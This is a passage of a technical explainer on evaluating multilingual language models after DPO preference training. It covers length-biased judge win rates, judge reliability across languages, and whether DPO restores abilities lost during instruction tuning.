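Replies also lack variety outside English. Davey and colleagues sampled 50 replies to each of 30 prompts in each language. On a similarity scale where 1 is identical in meaning, two replies from the same model averaged 0.86, compared with 0.66 for answers from two different people. The gap appeared in all 13 languages, ranging from 0.08 in Basque to 0.27 in Russian, but the study cannot show how much of it came from DPO.

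Incoherent text can also get a high variety score, which is why the smallest models seemed unusually varied in Japanese and Basque. If a Swahili model's variety score rises after DPO, someone should read the replies before treating the increase as an improvement.

### How length enters a win rate

AlpacaEval, a common English chat test, gives 805 prompts to the tested model and to GPT-4 Turbo. A judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, estimates the probability that the tested model's reply is better, and the average of these probabilities is the win rate. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, showed how easily length changes the win rate. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own ordinary replies was 22.9 per cent when they told it to be concise and 64.3 per cent when they asked for as much detail as possible.

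An invented example shows how this can mislead a team. A Swahili model and its DPO-trained version both explain correctly that sea water is salty because rivers carry minerals to the sea. The trained version adds a heading and three sentences that repeat the point, and the judge prefers it. Suppose the two versions are equally accurate on all 100 test prompts, with these results:

| Prompts | Trained model's replies | Comparisons it wins |
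|---|---|---|
| 50 | Same length as the original model's | 25 |
| 50 | Twice as long | 35 |

The trained model has a win rate of 60 per cent without being any more accurate. A length-controlled win rate estimates what the result would be if both models' replies were equally long. Dubois and colleagues fit a formula to the judge's preferences, which in simplified form is

$$P(\text{win})=\sigma\!\left(q+\phi\tanh\!\frac{\Delta}{s}+d_x\right)$$

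*q* is the overall difference between the models, Δ is the difference in length, *s* is the standard deviation of that difference, and *d*ₓ allows for prompts that suit one model better. The fitted value φ measures how strongly the judge responds to length. The tanh function flattens out, so very long replies gain little more than long ones. The length-controlled win rate leaves out the length term. In the example, *q* and *d*ₓ are 0 and the length term is about 0.85 for the longer replies, since σ(0.85) is 0.70. Without that term, the win rate is 50 per cent.

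This correction narrowed the range for GPT-4 Turbo to 41.9–51.6 per cent. It also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people compare anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98. It does not remove the effect completely. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) found that one model's length-controlled win rate still varied from 23 to 29 per cent depending on the requested length.

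The formula also has no term for headings or bullet points. If the trained model's replies were always longer by the same amount, the formula could not separate the effect of length from that of quality. When a reply is longer because it contains a useful extra fact, the correction may remove some of the credit it deserves. The comparison with Chatbot Arena supports using the method to rank models in general, but does not show that the correction works equally well in Swahili.

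Many judges also favour the reply they see first. *mR3* (2025) reports that DPO raised a Qwen3 model's multilingual win rate against GPT-4.1-mini from 39.1 to 45.2 per cent, with the opponent's reply always shown first. The gain is still informative because both versions of the model had the same disadvantage, but both win rates are probably too low. A team can avoid this bias by judging every pair in both orders.

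### How well judges work across languages

The M-RewardBench benchmark from Gureja and colleagues provides a first check on a judge. It has 2,869 pairs of replies per language, half of them on reasoning and the rest on chat and safety. GPT-4 Turbo did best in the original tests, choosing the better reply 83.5 per cent of the time. Zhang and colleagues have since measured 90.8 per cent for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 78.9 per cent for Magistral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral.

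These averages may overstate how well a judge can compare a model before and after DPO, because the two versions often write replies of similar quality. Gureja and colleagues tested judges on translations that people had rated. GPT-4o chose the better of two English-to-German translations 95 per cent of the time when they differed clearly in quality, but only 61 per cent of the time when their ratings were close.

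A judge may also reach different verdicts on the same content in different languages. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) measured agreement between languages with Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect). GPT-4o was the most consistent, but its best results were only 0.54 for yes-or-no judgements and 0.32 for grades. A judge can also be consistently wrong, as *When Languages Disagree* (2026) points out.

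M-RewardBench takes its labels from an English benchmark, so comparing judges directly with native speakers gives better evidence. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) had native or near-native speakers compare 2,205 pairs of replies in English, French, Spanish, Norwegian, Hindi, Urdu and Yoruba. Twelve judge models then assessed the same pairs.

The automatic judges chose the longer reply 64.9 per cent of the time, and human raters did so 60.2 per cent of the time. For judgements of overall quality, the gap between judges and raters was close to zero when the replies were of similar length, but 9.1 percentage points when one was at least twice as long as the other. In English, Norwegian, Spanish and Urdu, the judges favoured longer replies 7.5 to 8.9 points more often than the raters did. In Yoruba and Hindi, the judges favoured them slightly less often than the raters,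 who in Hindi strongly favoured longer replies. A length correction fitted to English judgements may therefore be wrong for another language.

Adding more judges did not solve the problem. The five best judges agreed with one another more than with people (Cohen's kappa of 0.46 against 0.28). In 12.8 per cent of comparisons of overall quality, all five gave the same verdict and the human rater disagreed. A majority vote of the five did slightly worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single judge. Asking judges for reasons also helped little, because their reasons were usually coherent even when people had rejected the verdict.

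The differences between languages are less certain than these overall results. Only one person labelled each pair, and outside English the test used about 20 translated prompts per language. Raters also seem to have applied different standards across languages, since they called 95.1 per cent of French pairs equally natural but only 2.5 per cent of Hindi pairs.

Researchers often don't check automatic judges against human or reference labels where this is most needed. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviews 33 papers that used automatic judges in multilingual or low-resource work. Eight made no such comparison, and three of those eight assessed low-resource languages. Another paper built a judge for five languages but checked it against human ratings only in English.

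### One model under two judges

Whether DPO appears to have worked can depend on the judge. Zhang and colleagues compared two models with their DPO-trained versions on m-ArenaHard 2.1, which has 498 prompts per language on coding, creative writing and mathematics. The 3B model is a version of TinyAya. The table shows each trained model's length-controlled win rate against its starting model.

| Language | 3B model, Qwen judge (%) | 3B model, Magistral judge (%) | EuroLLM-9B, Qwen judge (%) | EuroLLM-9B, Magistral judge (%) |
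|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 66.3 | 53.7 | 58.4 | 55.2 |
| German | 62.0 | 53.3 | 56.8 | 54.7 |
| Spanish | 61.3 | 54.9 | 57.0 | 53.0 |
| Danish | 61.0 | 49.3 | 53.8 | 51.1 |
| Italian | 60.7 | 50.4 | 54.5 | 53.9 |
| French | 60.1 | 53.5 | 58.3 | 54.4 |
| English | 55.5 | 47.4 | 54.9 | 56.9 |

When judged by Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the 3B model improved in all seven languages. When judged by Magistral-Small, it fell just below 50 per cent in Danish and English and was level in Italian. The standard errors are roughly 2 to 3 points, so the Magistral results do not show that DPO made the model worse in Danish or English, and most of the apparent gains in the other languages are also uncertain.

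Qwen's higher score on M-RewardBench is a reason to give its verdicts more weight, but the benchmark does not include Danish, where the two judges differed by 11.7 points. The reward model that ranked the training pairs was also built on a Qwen model, so the DPO-trained model may have learned preferences that the Qwen judge shares, although Mikhailov and colleagues found that judges from the same family agreed barely more than other judges did. Human ratings could have settled the matter, but Zhang and colleagues did not include any. The results for EuroLLM-9B are more convincing because both judges put it above 50 per cent in every language.

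The opponent also affects what a win rate means. Before DPO, EuroLLM-9B won 10 to 17 per cent of comparisons with Google's larger Gemma 3 12B under the Qwen judge. DPO narrowed that gap in five of the seven languages, but by less than 5 points. A very strong opponent can hide improvements. In *JudgeArena* (2026), for example, EuroLLM-9B had a win rate of about 2 per cent in Arabic, Polish and Ukrainian, so a change in either direction would be hard to detect. The starting model is a better opponent for measuring the effect of DPO, while a stronger model can show the remaining gap.

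### Translated and native prompts

The choice of prompts can also change the conclusion. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Is It Good Data for Multilingual Instruction Tuning*, tuned eight base models in Spanish, Russian and Chinese, using either instructions written by native speakers or instructions translated from English. Native instructions mostly gave better results on tests originally written in Russian or Chinese. On translated tests of mathematics and general knowledge, the two kinds of data did about equally well, so a team using only those tests would have concluded that translated training data did no harm.

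Results on open-ended questions were less consistent. Native instructions had their largest advantage when the questions were translated and GPT-4 Turbo was the judge, and little or none when the questions were native or Command R+ was the judge. Each set had only 50 questions per language, so chance or weak judging could explain this. The experiment tested instruction tuning rather than DPO, but the same test could mislead a team at either stage.

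Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Multilingual Instruction Shared Task*, criticise m-ArenaHard for relying on translation and concentrating on code and mathematics, which are not typical of how people use models in many languages. They prepared 100 everyday questions and adapted them to 19 more combinations of language and script, with native speakers correcting the wording. Forty-six of the questions mention something specific to the place or language, such as a local idiom. Adapting a shared set keeps the questions comparable between languages, but the topics are the same in every language. Native speakers should therefore write some prompts from scratch.

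Native raters can judge whether a reply sounds natural, which automatic judges do poorly. Mikhailov and colleagues found that automatic judges' extra preference for long replies was largest on naturalness. In *MENLO* (2025), which covers native-like quality in 47 language varieties, judges did better when they compared two replies and had detailed criteria, but they still fell short of human annotators. Kocmi and colleagues ask people to rate naturalness, coherence and instruction following separately, so the ratings distinguish a fluent reply that ignores the question from a clumsy but useful one.

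### A minimum set of measures

For each language, a team should run the same prompts through the model before and after DPO and take at least these measurements:

| Measure | What it would miss alone |
|---|---|
| Reply length, use of headings and lists, and how soon the answer appears | Whether the reply is correct or useful |
| Share of replies in the expected language | A poor answer in the right language |
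| Accuracy on questions with known answers | Unnatural wording and unhelpful explanations |
| Similarity between several replies to the same prompt | Errors, and incoherent text that counts as variety |
| Length-controlled win rate against the starting model, with two judges and both reply orders | Mistakes the judges share, and any effect of formatting |
| Native speakers' ratings, including some prompts they wrote themselves | Small changes, and factual errors that raters do not check |

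Lengths are comparable only within a language, because some languages need more characters or tokens to convey the same content. Raters should not know which model wrote which reply, and they should be able to call a tie, since automatic judges declare ties far less often than people do. With 200 comparisons and few ties, the standard error of a win rate is about 3.5 percentage points, so a win rate of 55 per cent would be weak evidence of improvement. At least two people should rate some of the same pairs so the team can tell how much its raters disagree.

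## Testing whether preference optimisation restores lost ability

A higher score after DPO shows that DPO repaired damage from instruction tuning only if instruction tuning had lowered the score. Checking this requires scores from the same model before instruction tuning, after it, and after DPO, but most published comparisons have only two of the three. The few with all three suggest that DPO can restore habits such as following instructions exactly and answering fully. There is much less evidence that it restores knowledge, or ability in languages outside the preference data.

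### Separating repair from avoided harm

For each test in each language, a team needs the score of the starting model (*B*), of the same model after instruction tuning (*S*), and of that tuned model after DPO (*P*). If *S* is clearly below *B*, the share of the loss that DPO recovered is

$$\text{recovery}=\frac{P-S}{B-S}$$

A fourth score (*D*), from running DPO directly on the starting model, shows whether DPO does less harm than instruction tuning. These invented Swahili results show three of the possible outcomes:

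| Swahili test | Start (*B*) | Instruction tuning (*S*) | Instruction tuning, then DPO (*P*) | DPO only (*D*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 60 | 50 | 56 | 59 |
| School mathematics | 40 | 36 | 45 | 41 |
| Following exact instructions | 45 | 52 | 63 | 55 |

Instruction tuning lowered the score on factual questions by 10 points, and DPO then recovered 6 of them, or 60 per cent. DPO on its own lowered the score by only 1 point, but this is not evidence that DPO restores lost ability, because that model had lost none beforehand. In mathematics, DPO recovered the full 4-point loss and added a further 5 points. Instruction following never declined, so its 11-point rise after DPO is entirely new gain.

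Total scores can still mislead, because they don't show which answers changed. Suppose instruction tuning lowers a model's score on a 100-question factual test from 60 to 50, with 14 correct answers lost and 4 gained, and DPO then raises it to 56. The model may have regained 8 of the 14 lost answers and got 2 others wrong, or it may have regained only 1 and correctly answered 5 questions that no earlier version had. Recovery is 60 per cent in both cases, but only in the first did the model regain much of what it had lost. A team therefore needs to keep the result for each question. It also needs more than 100 questions, since the 6-point rise in the first case has a standard error of about 3 points.

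Scores can also appear to recover by chance. If a team tests 30 languages and looks only at those whose scores fell furthest, some of the falls will be due to chance, and the next scores will tend to rise even if preference optimisation has no effect. The team can avoid this by choosing the languages with one set of questions and measuring recovery with another.

To help identify the cause of any recovery, the team also gives the instruction-tuned model more instruction tuning on only the chosen replies. If this restores the score as well as DPO does, the model did not need the comparison with rejected replies to regain the ability.

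### Seven models tuned for law and medicine

In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) measured losses and recovery across an unusually wide range of abilities. They took seven models from the Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 80 billion parameters, and adapted each to law and, separately, to medicine. They used three methods: instruction tuning on 60,000 examples, DPO on 126,000 pairs, and instruction tuning followed by DPO. About half of the data came from the domain and the rest was general. They then ran 28 existing tests of general ability, covering knowledge and reasoning, default behaviour such as length and refusals, and how reliably the models carried out instructions.

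All seven models had already been through their developers' post-training, so they could answer chat prompts at every stage. This makes their scores easier to compare than those of a base model and a chat model. It also means that the baseline already includes any loss from that post-training, such as Gemma 3's loss of grammatical accuracy.

Instruction tuning lowered scores by an average of 12.66 per cent of their starting value, and DPO lowered them by 2.43 per cent. In a second DPO run, Thede and colleagues matched the amount of data, the mix of domains, the learning rate and the batch size to those of instruction tuning. The average loss was still only 2.71 per cent, so DPO's usual gentler settings do not explain its advantage. The two methods learned from different replies, which may account for part of the gap.

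On LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, DPO alone did better than instruction tuning alone in five of the seven models, so teaching less does not explain why DPO did less damage in law. For Llama 3.1 8B, DPO improved on the starting model by 15.4 per cent and instruction tuning by 9.6 per cent. In medicine, instruction tuning did better in all seven models at classifying causal claims in research texts, but its training data included that kind of task, while the medical preference data ranked replies to people asking for advice.

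Multilingual ability was among the worst affected. It fell by about 9 per cent under DPO and by as much as 29.4 per cent under instruction tuning, with the largest loss in the Llama models. Gemma was largely unaffected. After training on legal data, the Qwen model with 80 billion parameters lost 16.4 per cent on the multilingual tests, but its scores on English knowledge and instruction following rose slightly, so those English tests alone would not have revealed the loss.

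The multilingual score combines 500 mathematics problems in ten languages, including Swahili, with 500 questions about passages in six languages. If the mathematics problems are split evenly, about 50 are in Swahili, which is enough to detect only a very large change. Some of the overall loss could also come from replies in the wrong language, since an English answer to a question about an Arabic passage would probably count as wrong.

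### What came back after instruction tuning

When DPO followed instruction tuning, several of the losses shrank. The Llama models' score for following instructions had fallen by 13.5 per cent, but after DPO it was 1.7 per cent below its original level. Their score for coverage, which measures how many of the key points in a reference answer appear in the reply, rose from 14.1 per cent below its original level to 4.8 per cent above it. Performance in mathematics partly recovered, while performance in programming recovered less consistently. The models also regained some of their ability to keep to earlier instructions over several turns, but notable losses remained.

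Thede and colleagues' charts of individual models cover the combined training, but they give no figure for multilingual recovery in their discussion. Their general conclusion that DPO can partly restore lost abilities is therefore not evidence that it restored multilingual abilities.

Some studies from earlier sections also measured all three points. The table applies the recovery formula to them. The first two rows give percentage changes from the starting model, and the others give accuracy in per cent.

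| Ability and model | Start | After instruction tuning | After DPO | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions, Llama models (Thede and colleagues) | 0 | −13.5 | −1.7 | 87% |
| Coverage, Llama models (Thede and colleagues) | 0 | −14.1 | +4.8 | Full, plus a new gain |
| French mathematics, MetaMathOctopus (She and colleagues) | 62.0 | 57.2 | 68.6 | Full, plus a new gain |
| German mathematics, MetaMathOctopus (She and colleagues) | 56.8 | 49.6 | 53.6 | 56% |
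| English mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B (Neuwinger and colleagues) | 84.0 | 67.9 | 68.5 | 4% |

Recovery seems to depend on what the preference pairs contain. In experiments by She and colleagues, the pairs were mathematical solutions, and mathematical ability recovered. Neuwinger and colleagues used pairs about refusing or answering requests, which almost eliminated excessive refusals but left mathematical ability at its level after instruction tuning. In the legal and medical experiments, the general half of the preference data covered chat, reasoning and programming, so the partial recovery in mathematics may reflect new learning rather than restored ability.

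The choice of reference model may have made recovery easier in the legal and medical experiments. DPO after instruction tuning normally uses the tuned model as the reference, but Thede and colleagues describe using the original model throughout. According to the DPO formula, the ideal policy is the reference model with its probabilities shifted towards better replies, so if the reference is the undamaged original, the ideal policy contains none of the damage.

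Suppose instruction tuning lowered the log-probability of a pair's chosen reply by 6 and that of its rejected reply by 2. With the original model as the reference and β at 0.1, the pair starts DPO with a margin of −0.4, a loss of 0.913 and a weight of 0.60. With the instruction-tuned model as the reference, the margin is 0, the loss 0.693 and the weight 0.50. Using the original model thus gives more weight to pairs where instruction tuning moved the model towards the rejected reply. This is an inference from the formula, but it is a reason to expect less recovery from the ordinary recipe, which uses the instruction-tuned model as the reference. Testing it would take only two DPO runs with different reference models.

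### DPO from an undamaged model

Zhang and colleagues have stronger multilingual evidence, but it is about avoiding the loss of ability, not restoring it. They started from two finished chat models, EuroLLM-9B and a 3-billion-parameter version of TinyAya, and used the same 20,000 prompts in seven European languages for each kind of training. They never applied DPO to a model that their own instruction tuning had damaged.

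The table shows how many points the models' scores changed after training on all seven languages together. The tests cover reading, knowledge, common sense and grammar.

| Training | TinyAya: average | TinyAya: worst language | EuroLLM: average | EuroLLM: worst language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning on the dataset's replies, translated from English | −7.5 | −11.3 (Italian) | −6.3 | −9.9 (Italian) |
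| Instruction tuning on the model's own best replies | −7.4 | −10.5 (Italian) | 0.0 | −2.7 (French) |
| DPO on the model's own replies | +0.1 | −0.5 (Spanish) | +0.4 | −1.3 (Italian) |

The main finding is that DPO caused no large loss, leaving both models close to where they began. Including the runs on single languages, it raised EuroLLM's score in 10 of 14 cases. Zhang and colleagues write that TinyAya improved in 11 of 14, but their results table shows improvements in 7, each by 0.6 points or less.

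The second row of the table helps explain the first. Here the models imitated their own best replies, which they could already write and which contain no errors from a translation system. This removed EuroLLM's average loss, although a 5.0-point rise in Italian offset smaller falls in four other languages. TinyAya lost almost as much as it had with the translated replies, so bad translations cannot be the whole explanation.

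Part of the gap may also come from the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step and was 40 times as high for instruction tuning as for DPO. Zhang and colleagues chose their settings after trying several, but they did not compare the two methods at the same learning rate. The matched run by Thede and colleagues suggests that a gap would remain, though perhaps a smaller one.

Scores also fell further with more instruction tuning. Training EuroLLM on the English examples alone lowered its scores in the six other languages by about 1.8 points on average. Training on examples translated into the tested language lowered scores by about 3.6 points, and joint training on all seven languages, with seven times as much data, lowered them by 6.7. The joint training also lowered scores by 5.2 to 8.2 points in Norwegian, Portuguese and Swedish, which were not in the data.

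### Whose replies, and which prompt

Another experiment trained EuroLLM on replies written by TinyAya. Imitating the best of these replies lowered EuroLLM's average score by 6.8 points, while imitating its own best replies did not lower it. DPO raised the average score by 0.2 points with TinyAya's replies and by 0.4 points with EuroLLM's own.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that DPO needs replies from the model being trained, and that the source of the replies matters more than their quality. A difference of 0.2 points is weak evidence for this. TinyAya is also the smaller and weaker model, so the two sets of replies differed in both source and quality. The results are more informative about instruction tuning, which did great harm with another model's replies, while DPO did almost no harm with either set.

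DPO can still do harm if the pairs are badly built. In the joint dataset, the two replies in a pair could be in different languages, so the prompt could not always match both. EuroLLM gained 0.4 points on average when the prompt was in the language of the chosen reply. It lost 0.6 points when the prompt was in a random language, and 0.9 when it was in the language of the rejected reply, with a 4.7-point drop in French. Matching the prompt to the rejected reply rewards the model for answering in a language the user did not write in. Italian rose by 7.3 points in that run, but the Italian average covers only three tests and moved erratically throughout these experiments.

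Zhang and colleagues also trained EuroLLM separately on Galician, Irish, Maltese and Welsh. In open-ended chat, the DPO model beat the starting model in all four languages and did better than the models trained by imitation. These results are win rates from automatic judges, which disagreed about some of the gains in the main languages. The win rates also do not measure whether the model kept its knowledge of Welsh or Maltese.

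The same comparison includes two released models from earlier multilingual preference research, and their low scores are not evidence of forgetting. Zhang and colleagues report that these models "degrade" the EuroLLM baseline by as much as 10 points in Spanish, but neither model started from EuroLLM, so the gap shows only that they are weaker on these tests. Showing a loss would require each model's scores before and after its own preference training.

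Testing recovery with this set-up would require one more run. The team would apply the same DPO to the EuroLLM model that lost 6.3 points in joint instruction tuning, then measure how far each language returned towards its starting score.

### Two projects for smaller languages

Podolskiy, Molokov and colleagues (2025), in *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery*, compared Gamayun before and after DPO. The model has 1.5 billion parameters and covers 12 languages, with a focus on Russian. Its instruction data was in English and Russian. For DPO, the researchers used an open preference dataset and added some of the model's own replies as rejected responses.

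| Test | After instruction tuning | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Following exact instructions, English (IFEval) | 40.7 | 56.2 |
| School mathematics, English (GSM8K) | 54.9 | 56.4 |
| Knowledge, English (MMLU) | 46.2 | 46.4 |
| Knowledge, Russian (MMLU) | 41.2 | 41.2 |
| Reading, Russian (Belebele) | 64.0 | 63.1 |
| Average of 15 Russian tasks (MERA) | 37.1 | 38.1 |

Instruction following improved greatly, while knowledge scores hardly changed in either language. Most of these rows have no base model score to compare against, so they can't be used to test for recovery. The exception is English MMLU, for which Podolskiy and colleagues report elsewhere a base model score of 43.9. Instruction tuning had raised that score, so DPO had no lost ability to restore. The improvement on IFEval is probably also a new gain, since base models are poor at following exact instructions.

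Dorkin, Purason and colleagues (2026), in *EstLLM*, report a result that looks more like restored ability. They adapted the Llama 3.1 8B base model to Estonian through continued pretraining on 47.9 billion tokens, then instruction tuning on 766,000 examples, then DPO without any preference data made for Estonian. The resulting model did better in Estonian than Meta's chat version of Llama 3.1 8B but worse on several English tests.

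They then added what researchers call a chat vector. This is the difference between the parameters of Meta's chat model and those of the base model from which Meta trained it:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{merged}}=\theta_{\mathrm{Estonian}}+\alpha\,(\theta_{\mathrm{chat}}-\theta_{\mathrm{base}})$$

The merge used an α of 0.5 and left out the parameters that represent individual tokens. If a parameter is 1.00 in the base model, 1.20 in Meta's chat model and 0.90 in the Estonian model, its merged value is 0.90 + 0.5 × (1.20 − 1.00) = 1.00. The calculation needs no further training.

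| Test | Meta's chat model | Estonian model after DPO | With chat vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following exact instructions, English | 81.1 | 75.3 | 81.7 |
| School mathematics, English | 77.1 | 72.0 | 77.3 |
| Knowledge, English | 69.6 | 63.9 | 66.1 |
| TruthfulQA, English | 52.4 | 36.6 | 36.4 |
| Following exact instructions, Estonian | 38.0 | 51.7 | 61.4 |
| National exam questions, Estonian | 50.0 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

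The merged model matched Meta's chat model in English instruction following and mathematics, and closed part of the gap in knowledge. It closed none of the gap on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Its Estonian also improved, although Meta's chat model is weak in that language. Dorkin and colleagues suggest that the chat vector carries instruction-following and reasoning skills that do not depend on the language. In a separate comparison with 74 Estonian-speaking raters, the merged model did significantly better in every category, including grammar and fluency.

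However, the English gap does not count as a loss under the recovery formula, because the Estonian model never had the skills of Meta's chat model. The two models were trained separately from the same base model. The Estonian model learned less in its own post-training, and adding the chat vector made up the difference. The experiment also has no scores from between instruction tuning and DPO, so it cannot show whether DPO narrowed or widened the gap.

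The same procedure worked less well on Apertus 8B. Its developers' chat model scored 78.1 on following exact instructions in English, while the Estonian version scored 66.4 after DPO and the merged version scored 71.0.

### Hidden or overwritten

A lower score after instruction tuning can mean that the model has lost knowledge, or that it still has the knowledge but doesn't use it in its answers. The difference matters because a few thousand preference pairs might change how a model answers, but they are unlikely to contain thousands of lost facts.

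The Llama models' loss of coverage seems mostly to reflect knowledge they still have but leave out of their replies. Instruction tuning also shortened those replies by 35.8 per cent, leaving less room for the points in the reference answer. DPO could therefore restore coverage just by making the replies longer. Thede and colleagues note that models whose default behaviour changed greatly often still showed their underlying abilities when prompted appropriately. They also warn that some of the recovery may be superficial, for example if the model pads its replies.

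Podolskiy and colleagues point out that small models often fail multiple-choice tests because they have not learned the format. Gemma 3 1B scored 23.0 per cent on MMLU before its developers' post-training, slightly worse than guessing, and 39.8 after it. Llama 3.2 1B rose from 31.2 to 45.6. Post-training probably taught these models to match an answer to its letter, which let them use what they already knew, rather than teaching them that much science and history in so short a time. If instruction tuning had disturbed a model's grasp of the format, a later stage could restore its score in the same way.

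Other losses look more like overwriting. In the refusal experiments by Neuwinger and colleagues, DPO fixed the behaviour it targeted but recovered only 4 per cent of the loss in mathematics. In the Qwen3 reasoning experiments, reinforcement learning ended the endless repetition that instruction tuning had caused, but accuracy stayed near 60 per cent. In both cases, the later stage improved the model's behaviour, but the model still could not solve some problems it used to solve. Trouble with the answer format also did not fully explain the older Llama models' decline in factual recall.

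A team can often find out which kind of loss the model has suffered without training anything. It can repeat questions that the model used to answer correctly, this time including two or three worked examples or requesting a full explanation. It can also compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the right and wrong answers. Suppose the Swahili model now fails 14 factual questions. If it gets 10 of them right when the prompt includes examples, most of the knowledge is still there, and DPO on complete, well-formed answers may bring it out. If it fails all 14 in every format, the team will probably have to teach those facts again or go back to an earlier checkpoint.

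A second check is whether the preference data contains the facts the model seemed to have lost. If DPO on English chat that contains no Kenyan dates of birth makes the model recall those dates in Swahili again, the model must have kept them, because the pairs could not have taught them. If the pairs do contain the dates, the model may have kept them or relearned them from the pairs.

### Why one stage undoes another

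The loss used in instruction tuning pushes the model harder than DPO's does. Take a written reply of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, which gives the whole reply a log-probability of about −139. Instruction tuning keeps raising this until the model gives that exact reply nearly all the probability. With β at 0.1, DPO nearly stops training on a pair once the chosen reply has gained 30 in log-probability relative to the rejected one, because the pair's weight is then below 0.05. If the rejected reply's log-probability doesn't change, the chosen one needs to gain only 0.15 per token, which raises each token's probability by about 16 per cent. The model's parameters therefore need to change less under DPO, and other abilities are more likely to survive.

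DPO restores an ability lost during instruction tuning only when the preferred replies move the model back towards the one that had it. A model with a single parameter θ illustrates this. Suppose the loss on the old ability is θ², so the ability works best at θ = 0, where training starts. Instruction tuning moves θ to 1, which raises the loss from 0 to 1. If the preference data favours θ = 0.3, DPO moves θ most of the way back and the loss falls to 0.09. If the data favours θ = 1.5, DPO moves θ further away and the loss rises to 2.25.

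This may be why outcomes differ so much between studies. Training on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions pushes the model back towards good mathematics, but there is no particular reason to expect this from pairs about refusals. Using the original model as the reference also pushes the model towards recovering its lost ability.

The example also shows a drawback of training in sequence. DPO moves the model from θ = 1, where instruction tuning left it, to θ = 0.3, which raises its instruction-tuning loss from 0 to 0.49. Training on both objectives at once, with equal weight, would settle at 0.65, where each has a loss of about 0.12. Fernando and colleagues prove a related result for real losses. But joint training does not by itself protect the old ability, whose loss at 0.65 is 0.42, worse than after training in sequence. Protecting it requires examples of that ability in the data.

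### Choosing a remedy

The best-supported way to deal with the loss is to avoid it. If the starting model already follows instructions and writes acceptable Swahili, a team can skip further instruction tuning and run DPO directly. Both the European-language experiments and the legal and medical ones support this. Saeidi and colleagues saw a similar benefit for English knowledge when they applied DPO directly to a base model, though chat quality was lower. Skipping instruction tuning does not suit a model that can barely write the language.

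When instruction tuning is necessary, the usual precaution is replay, which means mixing in data of the kind the model learned from earlier. Thede and colleagues compared training on legal data with and without general data and found no consistent benefit from replay. It protected some abilities in some models and made others worse. Replacing the legal data with a general instruction dataset gave equally mixed results, so specialised content was not the main cause of forgetting. However, they could not replay the models' original post-training data because the developers have not released it, and public instruction data may be too different to preserve a model's abilities.

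Replay during continued pretraining has had somewhat better results, though no test has isolated its effect. The Estonian mixture included English, code and mathematics, and the Llama base model's English knowledge score fell only from 64.9 to 62.7. Dorkin and colleagues compared this model with one whose continued pretraining used only Estonian, and raters had no significant overall preference. But the raters judged Estonian conversations, so the comparison does not show how much English ability the replay preserved.

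For a multilingual model, replay must include the languages the team wants to protect. The starting model can supply the examples by answering prompts in each language before tuning begins. EuroLLM's results suggest that imitating such replies causes little loss on average, but TinyAya's results show that this is not guaranteed, so the team should run a short trial first.

Merging is cheaper to try. In its simplest form, a team averages the parameters of the tuned model and the starting model:

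$$\theta=w\,\theta_{\mathrm{tuned}}+(1-w)\,\theta_{\mathrm{start}}$$

A lower *w* restores more of the old abilities and removes more of the new ones. Thede and colleagues tried this and several more elaborate merging methods on Llama 3.1 8B, and all had the same trade-off. Running DPO after merging regained some of the lost legal performance while keeping part of the benefit, but did not remove the trade-off. The chat vector improved both English and Estonian because it added skills from a second, well-trained branch, which averaging a model with its own starting point cannot do.

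Training fewer parameters does not reliably prevent the loss of ability either. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones. In the legal experiments, with a smaller added set, the model kept more general ability but learned less law. A lower learning rate had the same effect. Zhang and colleagues used LoRA in all their runs, and instruction tuning still lowered TinyAya's Italian score by 11.3 points.

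DPO is most attractive as a remedy when the team needs a preference stage anyway and the loss is in how the model answers, such as replies that have become too short or ignore parts of the request. For lost facts or a weakened language, merging the tuned model with the starting model is a better first attempt, because the starting model still has what the tuned one lost. If merging loses too much of the new ability, the team can repeat the instruction tuning with a lower learning rate and replay in the affected languages. Little evidence supports using DPO with only English pairs to restore a model's lost Swahili ability.

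These comparisons need little computing power relative to the earlier stages. In the Estonian project, continued pretraining of the Llama model took 10,592 GPU-hours and instruction tuning took 240, while DPO took 26. A team that has kept its starting checkpoint therefore usually has enough computing power for the extra DPO run that distinguishes avoided harm from repair, and for the second one with the original model as the reference.
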